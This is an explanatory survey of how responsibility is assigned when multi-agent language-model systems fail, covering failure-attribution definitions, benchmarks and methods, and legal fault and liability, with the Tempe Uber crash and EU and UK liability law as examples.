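Longer chains make the problem with shares worse. Suppose the job passes through n agents, any of which could have looked in the log, and the last one guesses as before. Each agent's Shapley share is 0.6/n. With two agents, a penalty of more than 3.3 times the share is enough to make an agent look, but with ten agents it has to be more than 16.7 times. Any fixed multiple is too small if the chain is long enough.

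A designer could instead penalize each agent in proportion to its marginal contribution, the whole reduction in risk it could have achieved alone. Every agent in the chain would have a score of 0.6, and a penalty of more than 1.7 times that score would be enough however long the chain was. With ten agents, the scores would add up to 6, so a company could not use them to divide the cost of the lost folder, but it could use a different measure for that and keep these scores for influencing its agents. An agent would face no penalty, though, if another agent's action was also enough to cause the harm, as with the two reviewers who approved a faulty change.

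Some researchers define responsibility for delegation or risk directly. Parker and colleagues describe Lorini and Sartor's work on "secondary responsibility", which an agent has when it influences another agent to do something. That would cover the first agent even though it deleted nothing. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* defines responsibility for making a harm too likely, whether or not it happens. With a limit of 10%, the two agents could be responsible for exceeding it even if the second agent guessed correctly. A designer could then penalise careless delegation without waiting for a loss, though someone would have to set the limit and estimate the risk.

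These incentives are predictions about agents that minimise their scores exactly, which real agents may not do. The planning and equilibrium papers discussed here contain theorems, small worked examples and, in Parker's case, a simulation of agents with fixed decision rules. None of them trains a learning agent or prompts a language model to take responsibility into account. Mu and Najib suggest combining responsibility with rewards in reinforcement learning as future work. A test could give language-model agents the folder task with and without a penalty on their shares, and count how often they look in the log, guess or pass the job on.

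## Finding the agent at fault after a failed run

When a team of language-model agents fails, the people who run it usually have a log and want to know which agent to repair. Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from that log, the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that most later work uses.

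### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues model agents as taking turns, so every step belongs to one agent. A mistake is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to change in response. When a run has several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues hold the agent that made the earliest one responsible.

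This definition applies the but-for test only to mistakes. An agent that searched the obvious website and found nothing might have saved the run by trying an unlikely one, but it made no mistake. The definition therefore needs a standard of correct conduct, and Zhang and colleagues leave that standard to the people who label the runs.

Like any but-for test, the decisive-error test fails in cases of overdetermination. Suppose two agents each put a wrong dose into the clinic's guide, for different drugs, and the clinic rejects a guide with any wrong dose in it. If only one dose is corrected, the clinic still rejects the guide because of the other, so the run has no decisive error. Chockler and Halpern would give each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Triantafyllou and Radanovic's searches on card games would also find the pair, because they test changes to several actions together.

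Zhang and colleagues' definition could avoid this problem because it requires the later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting the first dose would also correct the second, so the first agent's mistake would be decisive after all. But the first correction would then get credit for fixing an unrelated mistake. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, require only that the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step, so their definition has the same problem.

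Choosing the earliest decisive error is a convention. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation would have failed, which is why it blames the agent that should have caught the invented dose. The two rules also disagree about the faulty software change, if the reviewers answer one after the other and cannot withdraw an approval:

| Release rule | Decisive errors | Earliest decisive error | Step that made failure inevitable |
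|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | The coder's | The coder's | The first approval |
| Both must approve | All three agents' | The coder's | The second approval |

The earliest-error rule picks the coder in both cases, however carelessly the reviewers work. The inevitability rule picks a reviewer in both cases, but based on who answered first rather than who skipped a check. Applied strictly, it would also place the fault at the end of many runs, because a language-model agent might notice an old error at any time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* avoids this by considering whose job it was to catch the error, so its labels depend on the agents' duties as well as on cause and effect.

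### Labels and scores

Zhang and colleagues tested the task on Who&When, a benchmark they built from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and can last 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs and spent 23 to 31 hours each labelling them. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. The instructions asked for the single agent primarily responsible, so even a run with two independent errors was labelled with one agent. The experts based the labels on their judgement of what a correction would have done, not on reruns.

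*Seeing the Whole Element* measured how well its three annotators agreed on its 220 failed runs before discussing them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Many logs also contain more than one real error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found several labelled errors in 81% of the 143 logs in another benchmark, TRAIL. A method that disagrees with a label may therefore have found a different mistake that also mattered.

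In 2025, the best methods that Zhang and colleagues tested with GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Scores have since risen considerably. The table combines their results with those from Liao and colleagues and from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives the percentage of runs in which the method identified the right agent, then the percentage in which it identified the right step.

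| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1, 19.1 | 12.0, 4.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log (2025) | 51.1, 13.5 | 53.4, 3.5 |
| GPT-4o traces how errors spread (2026) | 66.7, 50.0 | 74.1, 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (2026) | 65.1, 52.4 | 67.9, 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (2026) | 66.7, 50.8 | 82.1, 35.7 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run would change a score by 3.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had their best result for finding the labelled step in long runs, at 39.3%. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all 126 short runs and reported similar figures. GPT-5.5 found 45.2% of the steps, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found 45% to 50% in repeated tests. The best current models still miss the labelled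 step in about half of the short runs and more than 60% of the long ones.

A company can learn from the verdicts on many failures even if it can't trust any single verdict. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on Magentic-One identified its web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error, as did the experts. That would be enough to decide which agent to improve first.

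### How the methods work

The simplest approach is to ask a language model. Zhang and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

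Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent at fault, while going through it step by step worked best for finding the faulty step. Combining the two, by first picking an agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on the long runs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as much text as a single reading of the log.

Hypothesis checking identifies the error first, then the agent responsible. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) turns each entry in a list of error types into a statement, such as that an agent departed from the task requirements. A model compares each statement with the whole log and classifies it as supported, contradicted or left open. If the log supports a statement, the model then names the agent or agents responsible. The method helps with errors that no single agent's messages reveal, such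 as two agents working from inconsistent assumptions. However, it checks whether an error occurred, not whether the run would have succeeded without it, so it is closer to looking for a breach of rules than for a cause.

Other methods convert the log into a graph. Each step is a point, and an arrow from one step to another means that the second used information from the first. CHIEF, which Liao and colleagues compare with their own method, ranks possible errors on a hierarchical graph of this kind, and *DCFA* (2026) has a model reason through the chains of dependency in its graph. Researchers often call these graphs causal, but an arrow shows only that information passed between two steps. Without the equation that a causal model would have, it can't be used to work out what the second step would have been if the first had been different.

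It is also hard to build an accurate graph, because the logs seldom record which earlier messages an agent used. If we assume that every step depends on all the steps before it, the graph gives no information beyond the order of the steps. Zhao and colleagues found that a method based on this assumption gave exactly the same ranking as sorting the steps by position.

Liao and colleagues add an account of how errors spread. For the clinic's dose guide, their method would work roughly like this:

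1. Find the step where the failure shows, which is the finished guide with the wrong dose.
2. Split the log into subtasks and draw the arrows between steps.
3. Follow the arrows back from the finished guide, then go forward again and mark where the error entered, where agents passed it on and whether anyone corrected it.
4. Look separately for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
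5. Choose up to two suspects from the error's path and two from the loops, and ask a model which correction would have saved the run.

Without the suspects from the error's path, step accuracy on short runs fell from 50.0% to 13.5%, and without the suspects from loops it fell to 33.3%. However, the method uses a model to predict the effect of each correction rather than rerunning anything. If several corrections seem sufficient, fixed principles favour blaming the step that introduced the error over those that passed it on. These principles would probably favour blaming the agent that invented the dose over the one that missed it.

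Some methods also consider what the agent knew. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs the judging model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly but still made a mistake. An agent that reasonably relied on a false figure would then escape blame, much as it would under the belief-based definitions.

### What the judging model encodes

A model may contain information about the right step even when it outputs the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every step in a log, then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the labelled steps from the rest. The probe scores each step in a new log and selects the one with the highest score.

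For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the labelled step in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long ones, while the best prompting method found it in 14.3% and 7.1%. To get this information into the model's answer, the researchers identified attention heads, the components that select which earlier text a model draws on, that tended to focus on the labelled step. They used a vote among these heads to choose a step, then steered the heads that produce the answer towards that step. This raised step accuracy above the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs, but made the choice of agent worse in three of the fourteen cases.

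Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the failure than their answers show. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark and the prompted models did not. The probes may have partly learned the annotators' habits, such as where in a run annotators tend to place the decisive error. The larger commercial models already do about as well as these probes when asked directly, and the study did not examine their activations.

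### What the log must contain

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that, for at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably find the fault from such a log. If a checking agent approves a wrong dose, its approval looks the same in the log whether the agent ignored the source or never received it. That difference matters under any definition of responsibility or blame that depends on what an agent knew or could have done.

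To fill this gap, the benchmark places a relay between the agents and their language model that records every request and response. Each log contains:

- the task, the team's design and code, and each agent's instructions and tools;
- for every step, the full text that the agent had in front of it, and its output;
- for every tool call, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded.

The benchmark's standard method uses an agent that can look up any step of a run. With full logs, it named the agent at fault in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. When they kept the full logs but withheld the correct answer to the task, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points for the agent and four for the step.

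### Rerunning the correction

A decisive error is defined by what would have happened had it been corrected, so the obvious check is to correct the suspected error and rerun the steps that follow. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tested corrections for up to three suspects per run, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. But it checked only whether the agents' behaviour improved over the next three steps, so it did not establish that any corrected run would have succeeded.

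Reruns can also show that some labels carry little information. Naagarajan and Streif studied single agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers by changing a database. They looked for the earliest change after which the agent could no longer reach the correct final state, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. This was mainly because most of the agents stopped before finishing a task they could still have completed, not because of overdetermination. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, stopping could itself be the decisive error, so these failures can still be attributed. But the label then nearly always falls at the end of the run, and on three sets of runs, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without using any of the run's content. Position is much less predictive on Who&When, where the best rule based only on position is right for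 16% of short runs and 12% of long ones.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis only by its effect on the agent's success rate. In its simulated back office, a single agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock. After a failure, another model chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continues the run five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. This comparison is necessary because an agent may do better on a second try by luck. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% succeeded.

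The study tested 13 models on 62 failures that the agents had repeated in most of their attempts. The best score, from Grok 4.7, was 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired. Some of these might contain two independent mistakes, which a single replacement could not fix, but the study does not establish this.

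In one run, two diagnoses one step apart had opposite effects. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. When seven models rewrote the email, the agent succeeded all five times, compared with one time in five when it repeated its own action. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded three times in five when it repeated its original refund. Agreement with other judges was a poor predictor of success at repairing runs. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth at repairing runs.

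A successful repair does not show who was at fault, because Canale and Soulis give credit for any replacement that rescues the run, including one that works around another agent's earlier mistake. What counts as a good repair also depends on which model continues the run. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) collected failures of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in simulated household tasks. Corrections chosen by rerunning the tasks with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the small model a chance of success 25 percentage points lower than corrections chosen by rerunning the small model itself. In one run, the best correction for the small model was to go to the fridge at the first step, while the larger model benefited most from going there at step 20.

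The same step in the same log can therefore be decisive if one model continues the run but not if another does. Baier and colleagues' causal shares change for the same reason when one bystander would have followed another's example. In a team, a correction has to work with every agent that acts later, and each may respond differently from one rerun to the next, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Investigators would do better to estimate how much the correction changes the chance of success.

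Two methods partly do this. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step at a time and scores each step by whether its replacement turns failure into success, although it sometimes predicts the result instead of rerunning. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at a step, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that interact. In the example of the two wrong doses, a Shapley calculation could give each agent half of the responsibility, while the single-step test finds neither responsible. Validation of *Causal Agent Replay* has so far used synthetic cases.

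### When an agent is the wrong answer

In Who&When, every possible answer consists of an agent and a step, so a broken search tool can never be the answer, just as a variable missing from a causal model can never be a cause. The annotators ran into this difficulty when a browsing agent returned nothing, and they had to visit the websites to find out whether the agent had missed the information or it was not there.

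Failures that start outside the agents are probably common. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the agents that deal with websites, files and other outside systems account for roughly half of the failures, and the paper suggests that unpredictable results from those systems are one reason. The paper assigns fault to functional components, such as a planner or a tool-using module, so it can also cover systems in which one model does everything. This locates faults inside the system more precisely, but not faults outside it. If a drug database returns a dose in the wrong unit and every agent handles it as instructed, the agents have made no mistake to correct, and a method that must name an agent will name one that was not at fault.

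The verdict that the run failed can also be wrong. For software tasks, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* treats test suite results as ground truth. If a faulty test rejects correct code, the "correction" that turns failure into success is whatever change satisfies the test, and the agent that wrote the correct code gets the blame. An investigator should therefore check the test before looking for a decisive error.

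Sometimes the fault lies in the team's design. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* stopped its reruns after three steps partly because many failures came from the design of the system, so even a good correction might not lead to success. If the clinic had given no agent the job of checking sources, correcting one invented dose would fix one guide, but the next invented dose would still get through. The useful repair is to add a check, but an answer that names an agent and a step cannot describe that repair. *ASCon* (2026) allows an answer to list several agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure, which would cover the two wrong doses. To cover the missing check, the broken database or the faulty test, answers would have to be able to name things that are not agents.

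## From a responsibility score to legal fault

A patient who got an overdose from the clinic's dose guide cannot collect damages from a program, whichever agent made the decisive error, and would have to sue the clinic or a company that built or sold the agents. The usual claim for accidental harm is negligence, which requires a court to decide several questions that the formal definitions only partly cover.

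| What a court asks | Nearest formal notion | What the court also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant have a duty of care and breach it? | Breach of a rule fixed in advance | A judgement on whether the rule required enough care |
| Was the harm reasonably foreseeable? | Degree of blame or blameworthiness | The beliefs a reasonable person would have had |
| Did the breach cause the harm? | But-for or NESS cause | A comparison with careful conduct, not just any alternative |
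| How large was the damage? | The outcome, which usually either happened or did not | An amount of money |
| Who can pay? | None | A person, company or insurer |

Criminal law also distinguishes between what people believed and what they should have believed. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) describes how the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, separates recklessness from negligence. Both involve a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but only the reckless person is aware of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score therefore moves from a test of recklessness towards one of negligence if it uses a reasonable person's probabilities instead of the agent's own.

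Courts must also decide how specific the foresight has to be. The developer of the dose-guide agents could easily foresee that a language model would sometimes invent a figure, but not that it would invent this dose for this drug. Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases where it is hard to identify any liable human with the usual tests of risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness.

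### The Hand formula

The best-known formula for carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947. A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss if it happens. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the size of the reduction.

The clinic's checking agent could have made a spot check at a cost of 1, which would have cut the chance of harm from 30% to 10%. If L is the loss from the harm, the formula requires this check when 1 < 0.2 × L, or when L is more than 5. Checking every figure would have cost 3 more and cut the chance by another 5 percentage points, so the formula requires the full check when L is more than 60. If each unit is a dollar, almost any overdose would justify the full check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score uses the same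 costs and probabilities but has no term for how bad the harm is.

*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess et al., 2025) proposes that computers use the Hand formula to test whether an accident was reasonably foreseeable. Experts would first build a library of driving scenarios and agree on how a reasonable automated car would behave in each. In the formula, the burden is the difference in expected reward between the actual car's best plan and the reasonable car's. The probabilities come from a moment when the car could already predict the accident and still prevent it, and the losses come from insurance or court data.

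In the example, a child runs into the road after a ball, and the car keeps going and kills him. The example uses average crash costs from the National Safety Council, including $1,869,000 for a death.

| | Quiet neighbourhood | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death, serious injury, no accident | 60%, 25%, 15% | 45%, 15%, 40% |
| Expected loss | $1,162,965 | $868,190 |
| Burden of stopping | $28,000 | $1,878,000 |
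| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The burden on the highway is high because the car behind would hit the automated car and might kill its passengers. That may be a good reason not to brake, but it doesn't make the child's death unforeseeable. The car's estimate was a 60% chance of death or serious injury. Even if the child had been certain to die, the expected loss of $1,869,000 would have been less than the burden, and the method would have classified the death as unforeseeable. The formula works better as a test of breach, since a driver can foresee an accident and still have no better option.

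Kraus and colleagues present the method as a research agenda and list many open problems. For example, the car's rewards must be in the same units as the losses, and little data is labelled for foreseeability. A standard for a reasonable automated car is still useful because it avoids having to establish what a particular system believed. It also allows for differences between software and human drivers, since software may predict movements better but read a cyclist's eye contact worse.

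### When several parties are at fault

Courts have long had to deal with overdetermination. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, describe two campers who each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge, though either alone would have been enough. The but-for test would excuse both campers. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, and the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules, instead count each camper's negligence as a cause. The NESS test and Halpern and Pearl's original definition give the same result.

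The next question is how much each party has to pay. Ferey and Dehez distinguish three systems in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016):

- Joint liability: the victim can recover the full amount from any wrongdoer, who then has no claim against the others.
- Several liability: each wrongdoer owes only its own share.
- Joint and several liability: the victim can recover the full amount from any wrongdoer, who can then claim the others' shares from them.

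The last two require a rule for calculating shares. Ferey and Dehez concentrate on cases where one wrong worsens the damage from an earlier one. Suppose company A's agent wipes a shop's order records, causing $40,000 of damage. Company B's agent then tries to restore them and carelessly overwrites the backup, adding $60,000. Without the first mistake, B's agent would have had nothing to restore and would have done no damage.

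The Shapley value averages what each company adds to the damage over the two possible orders. If A comes first, A adds $40,000 and B adds $60,000. If B comes first, B adds nothing and A adds the whole $100,000. A therefore pays $70,000 and B pays $30,000. This means A pays all of the first $40,000 and they split the remaining $60,000 equally.

A judge who thinks B was more careless can give B a larger share of the extra $60,000. With weights of 25% for A and 75% for B, A pays $55,000 in total and B pays $45,000. Ferey and Dehez call a division "unobjectionable" if each person pays at least the damage they would have caused alone and at most the damage they added. Under this test, A must pay between $40,000 and $100,000, and B must pay no more than $60,000.

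If B is bankrupt, the system of liability matters more than the formula. Under several liability with equal weights, the shop recovers only $70,000. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the full $100,000 from A, which then bears B's share.

An English court used the same structure in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, who had a weak leg from childhood polio, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim and sought a contribution from the trust. The court valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the damage from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%. The bank's share, including all the damage from the fall, was therefore £81,947, and the trust's was £84,006. Equal weights for the amputation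 would have made the shares £109,949 and £56,004.

Ferey and Dehez show that the Restatement's method leads to the same kind of division. The method first separates the damage into parts according to who caused them, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part. But every unobjectionable division corresponds to some set of weights, so the match with *Webb* shows only that the court respected the limits. The formula does not determine the court's choice of 25% and 75%, which was the hardest part of the decision.

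The equal-weight version has a firmer justification. Ferey and Dehez prove that it is the only rule for these chains that meets three conditions: the payments add up to the damage, nobody's payment depends on damage done before they became involved, and someone who does no direct damage pays the same as the next person in the chain. So if one company's agent does no harm itself but sets up another company's agent to do harm, the two companies pay equally.

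Fair shares may not give companies the right incentives. Ferey and Dehez note that minimizing the total cost to society can require the first wrongdoer to pay for all the damage and the second to pay again for what it added. In the shop's case, the payments would total $160,000, more than the shop lost. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds, by contrast, that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give injurers optimal incentives, essentially because the victim gets full compensation. That cannot hold in every setting. In the earlier example of the agents deleting a folder, each agent would still prefer not to look in the log even if the two penalties added up to the full expected loss.

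### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, and had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The driver was distracted by her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact.

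In a model that includes only the vehicle and the pedestrian, the death depended on her crossing and on the vehicle's failure to brake in time, so each is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. This model leaves out the driver. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. The model also attributes Uber's decisions about braking to the vehicle, which cannot pay damages. Adding the driver as a third cause changes the shares to 1/3 each but still leaves out the company.

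The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, so these findings do not rank legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

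*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) maps the responsibilities behind the crash. Its diagrams link each person, company or system to its tasks, and use labels such as "late" or "insufficient" to mark where a task went wrong. Uber's insufficient risk analysis affected the driving system's performance, the system gave a late warning, and the driver then intervened too late. The paper distinguishes between having a task, causing a failure, deserving blame and being legally liable.

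| Party | Contribution to the crash | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Did not watch the road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Poor risk analysis and driver monitoring, deactivated braking, weak safety culture | Civil liability not tested in court |
| Pedestrian | Crossed the road illegally | None |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Lack of oversight | None |
| Automated driving system | Gave a late warning | Cannot be liable because it is not a legal person |

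Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Ryan and colleagues warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for a system's output. They regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable in civil law.

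To judge Uber's choices under the Hand formula, a court could compare the burden of keeping Volvo's braking active with the reduction in expected harm. Uber made that braking available during automated driving after the crash, which suggests that the burden was manageable. However, the NTSB's findings do not establish that the braking would have saved Herzberg.

The diagrams show duties and connections that a single score omits, but they do not measure how much each party contributed. They also depend on which parties are included. Ryan and colleagues leave the pedestrian out of their diagrams because she had no task in the system, although they list her crossing as a cause.

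### Liability law in late 2026

The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), largely avoids the question of fault by making companies liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Claimants must still prove that a product was defective and caused their damage. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the starting date by one day, so the directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

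The new rules count software as a product, according to the European Parliament's summary, and online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable.

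ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive could therefore cover the overdose at the clinic, but not revenue a company loses when its coding agent releases faulty software. Contracts may leave such losses with the customer, as JPMorgan's terms do for its AI agent.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue, but the EU withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules after incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about bringing the rules back.

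The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for providers to assign four responsibilities in advance: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) recommends a detailed checklist for assigning them. These assignments apply within a company and do not determine who compensates a victim, but they could help an investigator establish who had the duty to manage a risk.

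British law on automated vehicles separates paying the victim from finding who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for injuries that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. It also protects the "user-in-charge", the person who could take over, from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. The Tempe driver's late reaction shows that a person may not take over in time. Giannini and Kwik, who analysed an earlier version of the British model, recommend testing whether people can take control when a vehicle signals them to.

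The Tempe crash involved only one automated system, so it offers little guidance on dividing fault among several. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that when agents delegate across company boundaries, decisions and records become scattered and it is unclear who was responsible. The argument is analytical and has not been tested on real incidents. Joint and several liability would protect the clinic's patient from part of this problem, but the company that paid would still need the other companies' records to work out how much each owed.
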